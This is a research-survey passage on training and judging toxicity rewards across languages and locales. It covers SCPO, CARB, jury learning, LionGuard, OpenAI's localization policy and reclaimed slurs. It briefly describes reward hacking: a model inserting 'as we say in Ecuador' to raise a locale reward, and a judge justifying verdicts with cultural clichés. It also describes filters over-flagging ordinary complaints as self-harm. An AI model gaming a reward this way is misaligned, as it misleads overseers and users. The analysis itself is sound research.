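When one standard both supplies the training labels and scores the results, a reward learned in English can work in 17 languages even if their speakers don't share a norm. Suppose 20% of a model's answers in some language contain insults with close English equivalents, and another 10% contain local insults. A judge trained mostly on English detects 90% of the insults with English equivalents and 20% of the local ones, so it labels 20% of all answers as toxic. Training then removes nine-tenths of the insults with English equivalents and none of the local ones. The judge now labels only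 3.8% of answers as toxic, while native speakers would find 12% toxic, mostly because of local insults.

Several of the experiments above have this weakness. Krasnodębska and colleagues used the same two safety classifiers to filter their training pairs and to score the trained models, with GPT-4o-mini deciding when the classifiers disagreed. Neuwinger and colleagues did better by using different models to write and judge the data, and two judges from another model family confirmed the direction of their main results. But language models can agree with each other and still disagree with local people, since the models may have learned similar standards from similar text.

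How much this matters depends on what the judge has to decide. In *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026), native speakers of five Indian languages reviewed a recent model's labels for whether chatbots had refused a request. They accepted almost all the labels except in Telugu, where the reviewer rejected 68 of 320. The reviewers saw each label before deciding, which may have influenced them. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) found that language-model judges agreed with each other fairly well about refusals of violent requests but only weakly about cultural sensitivity. A judge may therefore reliably identify whether a chatbot refused in Hindi but not whether its answer would offend people in Delhi.

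Judges can also be inconsistent across languages. *How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) had five models judge the same content in several languages. The review *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings and for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) reports that their verdicts agreed across languages with an average kappa of only about 0.3. It also describes a test in Indian languages in which agreement between people and models averaged 0.49 when they chose between two answers and 0.31 when they rated one answer at a time. In *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026), labels from a language model and from people differed by more than 5% in six of ten languages.

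A more accurate judge would not be enough to distinguish a shared norm from an English norm that has spread to other languages. Countries agree about most texts, and both norms predict the same labels for those. The predictions differ only for the small share of texts on which countries disagree, and a judge could match native speakers 95% of the time while being wrong about nearly all of these texts.

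A direct test would be to train a reward on English pairs and then ask people in each country to compare answers to prompts on which local norms might differ, such as the Thai question about the role of a monarch. If the reward predicted Thai annotators' choices about as well as other Thai annotators did, that would be evidence of a shared norm. Of these experiments, the Prism study came closest with its check by native speakers, but they judged whether answers were harmful, not which of two answers they preferred.

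## Rewards that vary by locale or community

In the three-locale example, the pooled reward favored the polite retort even though 90% of annotators in two of the locales preferred the one with *fregar*. Developers can avoid this by specifying whose standard the reward should apply, or by giving more weight during training to groups for which the reward performs poorly. There are five main approaches, and some projects combine them.

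| Approach | Input | Training objective | Data needed | Main way it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate reward for each locale | Prompt and answer | Predict the choices of that locale's annotators | Many preference pairs from every locale | Too few pairs to learn local norms |
| One reward told the locale | Prompt, answer and locale | Predict every annotator's choices, given their locale | Pairs that record the annotator's locale | The reward ignores the locale or attaches a stereotype to it |
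| Judge with a written local policy | Text and the local rules | Predict whether the text breaks a rule, and which one | Written policies and texts labeled against them | The rules miss a case, or the judge misapplies them |
| Model of each annotator, with a chosen jury | Text, annotator and background | Predict each annotator's own rating | Repeated ratings from many identifiable people | The model misjudges a whole group of jurors in the same way |
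| Protection for the worst-served group | Prompt and answer, sometimes with the group | Improve results for whichever group is doing worst | Known groups, or enough choices per person to infer them | One group's noise or scoring scale dominates |

### Separate rewards for seven countries

A separate reward for each locale would favor the answer that most people there prefer, but few countries have enough preference pairs to train a reward model from scratch. *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* (Oh, Deepak and colleagues, 2026) instead adapted an existing "global" reward model separately to Chile, South Africa, New Zealand, Australia, Mexico, Israel and Canada. It used chatbot ratings from PRISM and left out Britain and the United States, whose views it treated as the majority's.

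Their method, SCPO, has two steps. The first removes pairs on which the global reward already agrees with the annotator, because those pairs reveal little about what is distinctive in a country. The second gives each remaining pair a weight:

W = min(e<sup>(r₊ − r₋)/β</sup>, 1)

Here r₊ and r₋ are the global reward's scores for the answer the annotator chose and the one they rejected, and β controls how quickly the weight falls. This β is different from the one that limits how far a language model moves in training. If β is 1 and the global reward gives the annotator's choice a 40% probability, the pair's weight is 0.4/0.6, or 0.67. At 10%, the weight is 0.11. Training then minimizes the Bradley–Terry loss, with each pair's loss multiplied by its weight.

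Oh and colleagues reason that a small disagreement with the global reward probably reflects a real difference in taste, while a large one is more likely to be a mistake or an extreme view. This may work for tone and style, but it suits toxicity poorly because it discounts local norms most heavily where the global reward captures them least. Suppose the global reward doesn't account for the sexist sense of *fregar* and gives the retort a 95% chance of beating the polite answer. A Spanish annotator who chooses the polite answer then gets a weight of only 0.05.

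The table shows how often the rewards predicted the choices of participants whom the team had kept out of training. Guessing would give 50%.

| Training | OpenAssistant reward, average | OpenAssistant reward, Mexico | Tülu 3 reward, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (global reward) | 58.6% | 51.6% | 62.6% |
| All of the country's pairs | 62.1% | 60.9% | 62.9% |
| Filtering only | 46.9% | 52.9% | 39.1% |
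| Weighting only | 61.1% | 56.8% | 63.0% |
| Filtering and weighting | 62.7% | 67.7% | 61.4% |
| Filtering and weighting, tuned | 63.4% | 63.4% | 61.8% |

The paper's headline gain of "up to 7 points" comes from Mexico, where filtering and weighting beat ordinary training by 6.7 points. The average advantage was 0.6 points. Tuning raised the average to 1.3 points but cut Mexico's gain to 2.5. With Tülu 3, a larger and newer reward model, the best version beat ordinary training by less than 0.2 points, and ordinary training hardly improved on the global reward. The team kept about 15% of each country's participants for testing, so the result for a country with 40 participants would depend on six people.

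With the OpenAssistant reward, choosing pairs by their disagreement with the global reward gave an average accuracy of 63.7%, compared with 60.3% when the team kept the same number of pairs at random, so filtering did more than shrink the dataset. But the adapted rewards still missed most of each country's distinctive preferences. On choices that contradicted the global reward, the tuned version was right only 29% of the time, about the same as ordinary training (27%). Filtering alone raised this to 63%, but its overall accuracy was worse than chance.

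The rewards also matched national survey answers more closely. On a scale where 100 is a perfect match, the average for four countries rose from 83.0 to 89.7. The team had picked those countries because SCPO had done best there in the first test, but Australia's score still fell slightly.

All of this training used English conversations, even those from Chile, Mexico and Israel, and almost none of PRISM is toxic. The experiment is therefore better evidence of how to adapt a reward to a country's general tastes than of whether the adapted reward would detect a local insult.

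### One reward that knows the locale

Developers can also add the locale to the prompt and train a single reward on everyone's choices. *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (Ramesh, Hu and colleagues, 2024) writes this as r(x<sub>g</sub>, y), where y is the answer and x<sub>g</sub> is the prompt joined to a number or description that identifies the group. The reward can still score an answer differently in each locale, but it can learn from all of them that a threat is worse than a rude remark.

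Sharing can also erase local differences. *Rethinking Cross-lingual Alignment* (2025) examines methods that make a language model represent different languages more similarly. These methods helped knowledge carry over between languages but consistently made the models worse at culturally specific questions. One of its examples is "What is the emergency number?", which such a model might answer with "911" in every language.

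A country's name is also of little use to a reward model if the training data contain few people from that country. *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (2026) replaces the name with a few example choices that the reward model reads before scoring. One test reverses some of the examples and checks whether the model's judgments shift in the same proportion. In principle, such examples could represent a divided community better than a label, although somebody would have to choose them.

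*Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* presents CARB, a benchmark that tests whether reward models recognize culturally appropriate answers. It covers ten cultures, one for each of ten languages, so it cannot distinguish Spain from Ecuador. For each of 8,576 prompts, a reward model picks the best of four answers, and random guessing would be right 25% of the time. The prompts cover everyday cultural knowledge, values, safety, and language, such as idioms. The values questions come from the World Values Survey, and the safety prompts come from toxicity datasets, including RTP-LX.

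The best model, a general-purpose Qwen3 model used as a judge, picked the right answer 76.5% of the time. Its accuracy ranged from 69.9% in Arabic to 83.4% in German. The best conventional reward model, which outputs only a score, reached 73.0%. All of the leading models did well on safety and worst on values, where their accuracy also varied most between cultures.

A reward model can score well on safety without predicting which of two plausible answers local people would find more offensive. Language models wrote the correct answers using reference material about the right culture and the wrong ones using material about a different culture, and three annotators then checked 200 sets of answers per culture. A reward model can therefore pick the correct answer by rejecting those that don't fit the culture. The low scores on values are also hard to interpret, because people in the same country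 give different answers to the World Values Survey, and a single correct answer can represent only a national tendency.

CARB seems to be a useful test of reward models. The team trained copies of one language model with 17 reward models and tested the copies on cultural tasks. The reward models' CARB scores explained more than 60% of the variation in the results, while their scores on M-RewardBench, the translated English test, explained less than 10%.

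### Surface cues and Think-as-Locals

The CARB team edited answers about Arabic, Chinese and Spanish culture to find out what reward models respond to. Suppose an answer says that Spaniards eat twelve grapes at midnight on New Year's Eve. Replacing the grapes with cherries makes it false, so its score should fall. Removing the word "Spaniards", rephrasing the sentence or translating it should affect the score much less. Three of the ten models tested behaved this way. Scores from the other seven changed more after the superficial edits than after the change in content.

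Reward hacking is a particular danger when the reward depends on the locale. If an answer scores higher for mentioning Ecuador, the language model can raise its reward by adding "as we say in Ecuador" to a reply that people in Ecuador would not write.

The team's remedy, Think-as-Locals, trains a judge to write criteria for what people in a culture would consider a good answer before it compares two answers. The judge gets a reward of +1 for picking the right answer and −1 for picking the wrong one. It also gets a bonus if its criteria make the right verdict more probable than it would be with no written reasoning. The judge makes several attempts at each pair, and training reinforces those with above-average rewards.

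The team tested the method on the Arabic, Chinese and Japanese parts of CARB.

| Judge | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion parameters | 62.6% | 78.8% |
| Qwen2.5, 14 billion parameters | 63.6% | 82.1% |
| Qwen2.5, 32 billion parameters | 71.4% | 84.3% |

Even the smallest trained judge outperformed the much larger Qwen3 model, which scored 76.0% on these three languages. The trained judges were also less affected by superficial edits. But retraining a rival 7-billion-parameter judge on the same data raised its score from 54.6% to 75.5%, so much of the improvement may come from the training data, with the new method adding about three points.

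The bonus rewards criteria that lead the judge to the expected verdict, whether or not local people would accept those criteria, so a judge could learn to justify correct verdicts with clichés about a culture.

### Judges with written local policies

Developers can supply a judge's criteria instead of leaving the judge to generate them. *BabelSafe* (2026) describes BabelGuard-7B, a multilingual judge that takes a text and a set of rules. It reports whether the text is safe in general and which rules, if any, the text breaks, with a short explanation in English. The rules for Spain could forbid telling women to get back to the housework, and the rules for Ecuador could note that *fregar* usually means "to pester" there. Developers could change either set without collecting new preference pairs or retraining the judge, and people could read the rules and object to any they disagreed with.

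*SafeWorld* (2024) divides safety in each country into cultural safety (following social norms) and legal safety (obeying the law). Laws are usually available in writing, but norms about rudeness often depend on details that a short policy leaves out. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) gives the example of Japanese and Korean, whose speakers choose different forms of politeness for different listeners. A judge can't apply a rule about respect in those languages without knowing who is talking to whom.

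The survey proposes sharing some criteria across languages, such as factual accuracy, while adapting others, such as formality, to the language, dialect and setting. But judges are inconsistent across languages, so two countries could adopt the same rule and still get different labels.

### Modeling each annotator and choosing a jury

Most variation in offensiveness ratings is between individuals, not countries, which is an argument for modeling people directly. *Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) trained a model to predict how each annotator in a dataset would rate a new comment. The developer then chooses the makeup of a jury, for example six women and six men, and the model predicts each juror's rating.

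The model predicts how each annotator would rate a comment, somewhat as a film recommendation system predicts a viewer's ratings. It combines a representation of the comment with one of the annotator and one of each group the annotator belongs to. Training minimizes the squared difference between the predicted and actual ratings. To reach a verdict, the program draws many juries that fit the developer's description, averages the predicted ratings within each jury and takes the median of those averages. This limits the effect of a few jurors whose ratings the model predicts badly.

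In the earlier example, three Ecuadoreans rated the *fregar* reply 1, 1 and 2, and two Spaniards rated it 4 and 5. If those ratings were typical, an all-Ecuadorean jury would give it about 1.3, an all-Spanish jury 4.5, and a jury with equal numbers of each 2.9. A developer could use a different jury for each locale, or add seats for the people a comment targets. Gordon and colleagues describe a version that changes the jury depending on the topic of discussion.

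The model, which predicts how each annotator would rate a comment, was trained on 107,620 comments with five ratings each, from 17,280 annotators who had each rated at least 20 comments. On a scale from 0 to 4, its predictions for individual annotators were off by an average of 0.62, compared with 1.05 for a standard classifier that predicts the same rating from everyone. Eighteen moderators of online communities then designed their own juries of annotators. These juries had 2.9 times as many non-White members as the dataset would have supplied by default, and they changed 14% of the classifier's decisions.

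The 14% shows that the choice of jury matters, but not that the new decisions were better. The moderators also chose from traits such as gender, race, age and politics. A version for locales would need a record of each annotator's country and enough annotators from each one. If the model had never learned how Spaniards hear *fregar*, it would mispredict every Spanish juror's judgment in the same way, and drawing more juries would not help.

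Evidence is mixed on whether such background information improves predictions. Xu and Jurgens cite work in which adding demographic traits brought limited gains, and a later study in which models trained with those traits seemed to rely mostly on clues about individual annotators. Those clues are missing for a new user with no rating history.

### Protecting the worst-served group

The methods so far help the reward represent different standards. A developer who wants one language model for everyone still has to decide how to combine them. Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, try to make the model as good as possible for the group it serves worst. Their method does not require anyone to say which group they belong to:

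1. Start with several reward models, one for each expected group.
2. Assign each annotator to the reward model that best predicts their choices.
3. Retrain each reward model on its own annotators, and repeat the second step until the assignments settle.
4. Train the language model, at each stage improving its answers for the group whose average reward is currently lowest.

An initial experiment measured how much a pooled reward harms a minority. When the two groups were the same size, the reward predicted the second group's choices 70% of the time. Its accuracy for that group fell to 49% when the first group was twice as large, and to 42%, which is worse than guessing, when the first group was ten times as large.

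In one comparison, a model trained with a method that sorts annotators into groups gave better answers than the starting model 57.8% of the time by one group's standards and 55.6% by the other's. With a pooled reward and a ten-to-one majority, the figures were 56.0% and 45.0%. A pooled reward with equal numbers from each group reached 55.9% and 52.6%, so balanced recruitment gave the second group much of the same protection. GPT-4 simulated the annotators and judged the answers to 50 test prompts. The two simulated groups had clearly different preferences, and the method sorted every annotator correctly. Real annotators would be harder to sort, since people in D3CODE agreed barely more with others from their own region than with people from elsewhere.

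Only the gaps between scores carry information, so the developer also has to choose a zero point for each group before comparing their rewards. This choice can change which policy is best for the worst-served locale, even when the votes stay the same. In the three-locale example, if the polite answer B scores 0 everywhere, the retort A scores −0.85 in locale 1 and +2.20 in the others. Ignoring the penalty for moving away from the starting model, the best policy for the worst-served locale is then always to write B, which leaves every locale at 0. If A scores 0 everywhere instead, B scores +0.85 in locale 1 and −2.20 in the others, and the best policy is always to write A.

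Ramesh and colleagues avoid this problem by comparing how badly the model predicts each group's choices. They minimize the largest group loss:

min<sub>π</sub> max<sub>g</sub> L(π, D<sub>g</sub>)

Here π is the language model, D<sub>g</sub> contains group g's preference pairs, and L is the average loss on those pairs. When a group's loss is high, the method increases that group's weight in later training. Because the prompt also identifies the group, the model can give different groups different answers. The method therefore affects how well the model fits each group's preferences more than which group's preferences it follows.

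The team tested the method with a small Gemma model and survey answers from Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan. It improved accuracy for the worst-served countries and narrowed the gap between the best-served and worst-served. However, they treated the most popular answer in each country as the preferred one, which removes disagreement within a country before training starts.

This objective can give too much weight to a locale whose people really disagree. Even a perfect model would have an average loss of 0.61 in locale 1, where 30% prefer A, and 0.33 in the other two, where 90% do. The method would keep giving locale 1 more weight, even though its higher loss comes from disagreement among its people rather than model error. Ramesh and colleagues acknowledge that protecting the worst-served group can lower average performance and offers little benefit when groups are balanced and equally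 hard to learn.

### Local safety classifiers in Singapore

People in Singapore mix English, Chinese, Malay and Tamil, and often speak Singlish, an English-based creole. *LionGuard 2* (Tan, Chua and colleagues, 2025) describes a locally built safety classifier for these languages, which the Singapore government uses to check text entering and leaving its chatbots. The classifier is a filter, but developers could also use its scores as part of a reward.

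The classifier uses an OpenAI model to convert each text into a list of numbers, which a network with fewer than a million parameters turns into scores for six kinds of harm. The team trained the network on 26,207 texts, including 20,333 comments from Singaporean forums, and can retrain it in under two minutes. The labels came from three language models, which the team chose because they agreed best with six human annotators.

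Tan and colleagues measured performance with F1, a score from 0 to 100 that combines the share of harmful texts a classifier catches with the share of its warnings that are correct. Training only on local comments gave an average F1 of 80.3, compared with 45.3 for public English datasets alone and 81.5 for both together. Adding comments that a language model had translated into Malay and Tamil made the classifier worse, perhaps because the translations lost some of the toxicity.

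*Lost in Localization* (Chua, Tan and colleagues, 2025) presents RabakBench, a test with 1,341 Singlish texts and their translations into Chinese, Malay and Tamil. The table compares the paper's results for several general-purpose filters with those Tan and colleagues report for LionGuard 2. Of the texts, 76.6% are harmful, and the last row shows what a program would score by calling every text harmful.

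| Filter | Singlish | Tamil | Average of four languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| LionGuard 2 | 88.1 | 66.6 | 80.2 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 79.0 | 83.3 | 82.3 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard 20B | 81.7 | 76.7 | 81.7 |
| LlamaGuard 4 12B | 60.5 | 73.8 | 63.6 |
| WildGuard 7B | 78.9 | 2.3 | 47.3 |
| Perspective API | 37.8 | 1.0 | 28.4 |
| Flagging every text | 86.7 | 86.7 | 86.7 |

LionGuard 2 did best in Singlish, the variety on which it had the most local data. But two newer general-purpose filters slightly outperformed it on average and did much better in Tamil, so a local classifier is not always the better choice. The comparison also favors LionGuard 2 in some ways. The same research group built the classifier and the test, and used the same three language models to label the training data and the test data. About a fifth of the test texts were generated to expose mistakes by existing filters, including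 the first LionGuard.

None of the filters beat the last row on average, so F1 on this test mostly measures missed harm and reflects little about false alarms. False alarms matter for local speech. Chua and colleagues cite the phrase "jump down MRT track", which refers to Singapore's metro. Their human annotators recognized it as a common way to express frustration, but most filters flagged it as a serious risk of self-harm. A language model trained with such a filter could learn to answer ordinary complaints with crisis advice.

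The Chinese, Malay and Tamil versions of RabakBench keep the Singlish labels, so the test can't show whether Tamil speakers would judge the texts differently. *SEA-SafeguardBench* (2025) adds that RabakBench mostly reflects how people talk to each other in forums, not how they talk to chatbots. Its own test covers seven Southeast Asian languages, and native speakers wrote or checked every example.

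### Thin data and people who don't fit one locale

Local data are hard to replace, but detecting a modest difference between two locales takes a lot of them. Suppose 48% of people in one country and 53% in another find an answer offensive. Researchers would need about 1,600 judgments of the answer in each country to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. A reward model can learn from similar answers, so it needs fewer judgments of any single one, but this helps less with a rare local slur.

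*Partial pooling* is a compromise between one reward for everyone and a separate reward for each group. Xu and Jurgens describe it as the most successful way to model annotators who share some tendencies but not others. In a simple version, a developer treats the overall result as 30 extra votes in each locale. If 48% of all annotators prefer answer A, but 9 of the 10 annotators in a small locale do, the estimate for that locale is (9 + 14.4)/40, or 58.5%. If 270 of 300 annotators there preferred A, the estimate would be 86%. This protects against noise, but it pulls the locales with the least data closest to the majority.

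Using a reward that varies by locale requires identifying which locale applies. Suppose 20% of a chatbot's Spanish-speaking users live in Ecuador, and a program that predicts whether a user lives there is right 90% of the time, both for users who do and for users who don't. Of the users it places in Ecuador, 31% would actually live elsewhere. Asking users where they live would reduce these errors but would not resolve every case. An Ecuadorean living in Madrid may know both meanings of *fregar*. And if a man in Quito asks for a retort to send to a woman in Seville, his location is not enough to go on, because she is the person the retort may insult.

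*Beyond a Global Norm* (2026) suggests adjusting a model's sensitivity to toxicity for each user at runtime, without retraining. That suits people who don't fit one locale, and it avoids guessing their values from their country. It works best when only the user will read the answer, because a setting that lets someone read crude jokes could also help them write abuse to somebody else.

Locale labels can also lead to stereotyping. Xu and Jurgens warn that when a model has coarse labels and little data about a group, its predictions may reflect stereotypes, even if the developers meant to give that group a voice. Treating the group as a unit also hides disagreement within it. Oh and colleagues raise the same concern that their country rewards could obscure the views of minorities in each country.

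Developers could divide countries further, but the groups would soon become very small. Three age bands and two genders would split a country's 40 participants into six groups of about seven people. Developers would also have to collect personal information from every annotator, and from every user whose standard they wanted to apply.

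## How deployed systems handle local norms

Rewards that vary by locale are still mostly experimental. Companies with public chatbots seldom describe their rewards in detail, but some publish rules for how their models should behave, and a few of those rules concern countries and cultures. Social media companies have been applying one set of rules in many languages for longer, and their mistakes show what can go wrong.

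### OpenAI's localization policy

OpenAI's *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (6 February 2026) explained how the company would adapt ChatGPT to a country. According to OpenAI, governments had asked for more than translated systems. Its program for them, OpenAI for Countries, aims to localize a model that is otherwise the same everywhere. One pilot gives students in Estonia a version of ChatGPT that follows local curricula and teaching methods. Because the pilot concerns schooling, it provides little evidence of how OpenAI would handle an insult that is more offensive in Estonia than elsewhere.

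Under OpenAI's localization policy, localized versions of ChatGPT may differ in language and tone but not in "the substance or balance of facts". If local law requires OpenAI to leave something out, ChatGPT must tell the user in each affected response what type of information is missing and why. OpenAI also promises to identify any information it adds. No localized version may facilitate violence, persecution or mass surveillance, and nobody may use one to manipulate people or erode their participation in civic life.

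Much of the disagreement about toxicity is about tone. A curt reply and a polite one can contain the same facts, so the policy allows for local norms about rudeness. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), a longer document that sets out the company's rules for its models, determines how far those norms can apply. The October 2025 version gives each rule a level of authority. In consumer products such as ChatGPT, localization may override only the lowest level, called guidelines, unless the law requires the change.

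| Rule | Level | Who can override it | Can localization override it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No hateful content aimed at protected groups, including slurs and insults | Root | Nobody | No |
| No erotica or extreme gore, except in suitable contexts | System | OpenAI | No |
| No gratuitous abuse or harassment | User | Developers and users, if they ask explicitly | No |
| An objective point of view | User | Developers and users, if they ask explicitly | No |
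| No swearing | Guideline | Developers and users, even implicitly | Yes |

A national version of ChatGPT could swear more freely than the global one, but it could not insult people unless a user asked it to.

These rules can give different answers in different countries even without localization. Suppose a user asks ChatGPT for a retort, and the one with *fregar* is a possible reply. In Ecuador, the abuse rule allows it as an ordinary insult that the user requested. In Spain, where it can be sexist, the rule on hateful content forbids it regardless of what the user asks. That rule does not specify whose understanding of a word counts, so the people or models that label the training data have to decide.

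### Legal exceptions and products for organizations

The exception for legal compliance could matter more than the freedom to change tone. The February policy states that localization will not override binding rules. It doesn't repeat the exception there, but it then describes how ChatGPT will indicate content removed for legal reasons. A law banning criticism of a country's ruler could change the balance of what ChatGPT tells people about him, provided that each response includes a notice. The notice requirement is more specific than the 2025 Model Spec's promise of "further transparency" about significant changes due to local laws. A notice helps users realize that content is missing, although they still can't read it.

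The commitments on localization and transparency apply to products that OpenAI offers directly to consumers. OpenAI encourages, but doesn't require, outside developers and the administrators of organizations' ChatGPT subscriptions to follow them too. The Estonian pilot is part of ChatGPT Edu, a product for educational institutions, so the commitments are probably optional there. The bans on facilitating severe harms and on manipulation apply to every product.

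### The Model Spec of October 2026

OpenAI reorganized these rules on 29 October 2026. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* groups them under five values: following people's intentions faithfully, limiting harm, being honest and open, supporting people's ability to make their own choices, and acting with care. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the new text with the previous version and found that the "red line" principles had not changed. The 2025 version included the limits on localization among those principles, so those limits probably remain.

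The new version also tells models to follow relevant social and professional norms. As 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定* (2026) explains, this rule comes under the value of care, which extends beyond the user to people who appear in the model's work or rely on it. If a man in Quito wants a retort to send to a woman in Seville, the model should consider her as well as him. However, a rule to follow relevant norms doesn't settle which norms are relevant when Ecuador's and Spain's differ.

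OpenAI removed most of its detailed style guidance, leaving models to adapt to what people prefer. Objectivity remains a stronger default. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), users can ask for a particular perspective, but the model should not assume they want one because it thinks they would like to hear it. This seems to rule out giving someone in Cairo a conservative answer about religion just because they live there. Tone could still vary, preferably based on preferences the user has shown rather than a national average.

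### Published rules and actual behavior

The rules in OpenAI's Model Spec are training goals that models don't always meet. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, notes that OpenAI admits its models "do not yet fully reflect" the document.

*SpecEval* (2025) tested 16 models from six developers against published rules. Claude 3.7 Sonnet followed the constitution written by its developer, Anthropic, 84% of the time on average. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 averaged 79%, with lower scores on some important rules, such as avoiding political manipulation. Newer models have replaced both, so these figures are only a rough guide to current behavior. Language models judged the answers, and a judge that misses a local insult would record a violation as compliance.

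Anthropic's earlier rules dealt with culture more directly. The principles it published in 2023 for training Claude included choosing the answer least likely to offend people from non-Western traditions. A language model used such principles to choose between answers, and its choices were used to train the reward. This is an unusually clear public example of a cultural norm entering a reward, but it is crude because "non-Western" covers both Thailand and Egypt, and a language model made the judgments instead of people in either country. Anthropic's current constitution emphasizes character and virtue, as Mowshowitz points out, while OpenAI's Model Spec relies more on rules.

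### ChatGPT in the United Arab Emirates

On the day OpenAI published its localization policy, the news site Semafor reported a much more contentious example. In *OpenAI in talks with Abu Dhabi's G42 to create specialized ChatGPT version*, Albergotti (2026) wrote that OpenAI was working with the Emirati technology company G42 on a version for the United Arab Emirates. OpenAI officials told him the version was for the country's government to use. Unnamed people familiar with the matter said it would also accommodate the country's "political outlook, and speech restrictions".

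The Decoder's *OpenAI's UAE deal with G42 shows AI models are cultural products* cites a single unnamed source for the claim that the UAE wants the chatbot to project a political line consistent with the monarchy's. OpenAI may not have agreed to this. G42 has close ties to the state through its head, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, who is the president's brother and national security advisor.

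OpenAI reportedly planned to keep the global version of ChatGPT available in the UAE, with adjustments for local law. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Looks to Localize ChatGPT for UAE Market* (2026), users would see a notice instead of a silent refusal when a request ran into legal limits. That plan matches the February policy.

The government version is harder to reconcile with the policy. A consistently pro-monarchy chatbot would conflict with the promise not to change the balance of facts, but that promise is optional for products made for organizations, which might include a version for a government's own use. The 2025 Model Spec also lets developers override the objective point of view. The rules against manipulation and eroding civic participation would still apply, but their effect would depend largely on whether OpenAI considered promoting a political line to be manipulation. The UAE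 was the first partner in OpenAI for Countries, a program that OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate UAE* describes as "rooted in democratic values".

OpenAI was adapting an existing model instead of training a new one, partly to save money. The reports don't make clear whether it trained the model with a reward. OpenAI could train the model on preferences from Emirati annotators, train it to imitate examples written for the purpose, or do both. These methods could produce similar answers but would give ordinary Emiratis very different amounts of influence over them.

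### The word "shaheed" on Facebook and Instagram

The Arabic word *shaheed* has several meanings but is often translated as "martyr". Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, used to treat the word as praise whenever a post applied it to someone on the company's list of dangerous people, and removed the post. Meta told its Oversight Board, which reviews its moderation decisions, that *shaheed* led to more removals than any other word or phrase on its platforms.

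In a March 2024 opinion, the Board concluded that the rule was too broad. People also use *shaheed* for those who die in accidents, crimes or wars, and a journalist might use it to report a death without approving of anything the dead person did. The Board recommended removing such posts only if they also contained a sign of violence, such as a picture of a weapon, or broke another rule. Meta broadly accepted the recommendation in July 2024.

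Meta's old rule fixed one meaning in advance, much as a translator might always render *fregar* as "scrub". Even a moderator who understood the post perfectly would have had to remove it, so recruiting more Arabic speakers would not have corrected those labels. The Board's solution also applied a single standard to every country, but it required moderators to look at the rest of the post.

### Reclaimed slurs

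The meaning of a slur can depend on the speaker, because members of the group it targets sometimes reclaim it to express pride or friendship. In *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026) studied how members of three communities that reclaim slurs think moderation should treat this use.

The team gathered about 12,000 posts from X and existing datasets and chose 100 for each of three words: the f-word (here, a slur for gay men), the n-word and the b-word. They recruited 21 annotators through Queer in AI, Black in AI and Women in ML, which are networks for people who work in artificial intelligence. Six annotated posts with the f-word, six the n-word and nine the b-word. (One passage in the paper swaps the numbers for the f-word and b-word, but its counts of missing answers fit these.)

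For each post, annotators said whether the word was derogatory, whom it was aimed at, and what kind of reclamation it might be. They then said whether they would want a moderation program to report the post as hate speech, first if the author belonged to the group and then if the author didn't.

The table shows how much annotators agreed, measured with Krippendorff's alpha. It also shows the average gap between the share of annotators who would report a post and Perspective's "identity attack" score for that post.

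| Word | Agreement: is it derogatory? | Agreement on reporting: author in the group | Agreement on reporting: author outside it | Gap from Perspective: author in the group | Gap from Perspective: author outside it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| F-word | 0.27 | 0.17 | 0.24 | 0.31 | 0.30 |
| N-word | 0.19 | 0.17 | −0.06 | 0.42 | 0.14 |
| B-word | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.18 | 0.22 |

Agreement was low for every word, even though all the annotators belonged to the community in question. Agreement on reporting was no higher than in the German experiment on tweets about refugees. When annotators had to identify the type of reclamation, they were unanimous on only 3% to 7% of the posts, and in nearly all of those cases they agreed that there was no reclamation.

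The negative alpha for the n-word may reflect nearly uniform answers rather than deep disagreement. If annotators would report nearly every post by an outsider, they would agree most of the time, but alpha would discount most of that agreement as expected by chance. For example, if 95% of all answers were "yes", two answers chosen at random would match about 90% of the time.

Some disagreement came from differences in background knowledge. Two annotators gave opposite labels to a tweet about people wanting "a lemonade moment", because one took it as a reference to Beyoncé and the other thought it was nonsense. Other annotators found it hard to judge a post without knowing who had written it. Chance and colleagues interviewed seven of the annotators and found that people's personal histories with a word also affected how they understood it.

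Perspective's scores for the n-word were much closer to annotators' views when they imagined an author outside the Black community. Perspective gave none of the 100 posts a score below 0.40. Small panels account for some of the gaps in the table. If exactly half of a community would report a post, the share in a random panel of six would differ from that figure by 0.16 on average, so even a perfect score would appear off by that much. This could explain the gap of 0.14 for authors outside the group but not the gap of 0.42 for authors in it. Perspective had no information about the authors, so it could not have matched both sets of answers.

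Some of Perspective's errors didn't depend on the author's identity. It gave a high toxicity score to a post about smoking 20 cigarettes at once, because the British slang for cigarettes is also a slur. It also penalized a paraphrase of lyrics by the rapper Noname. A developer who used these scores as a reward would discourage a language model from discussing smoking in British English or quoting some Black musicians.

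The study is too small to measure what any of these communities thinks. Only 21 of the 54 people who volunteered finished the task, all came from professional networks, and Chance and colleagues say they did not aim for a representative sample. They also chose posts that another toxicity classifier rated as either highly toxic or not toxic, so the posts are not typical of how people use these words. But the low agreement is still a problem for any plan to let "the community" set the standard for a reclaimed word, because annotators recruited from the right group can bring knowledge that outsiders lack and still disagree with each other.

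The same problem arises when a user asks a chatbot to use a reclaimed slur. The 2025 Model Spec forbids slurs in hateful content about protected groups but allows them in educational or critical discussion. A gay user's request for a joke to share with his friends fits neither case neatly, and the model can't verify who he is.

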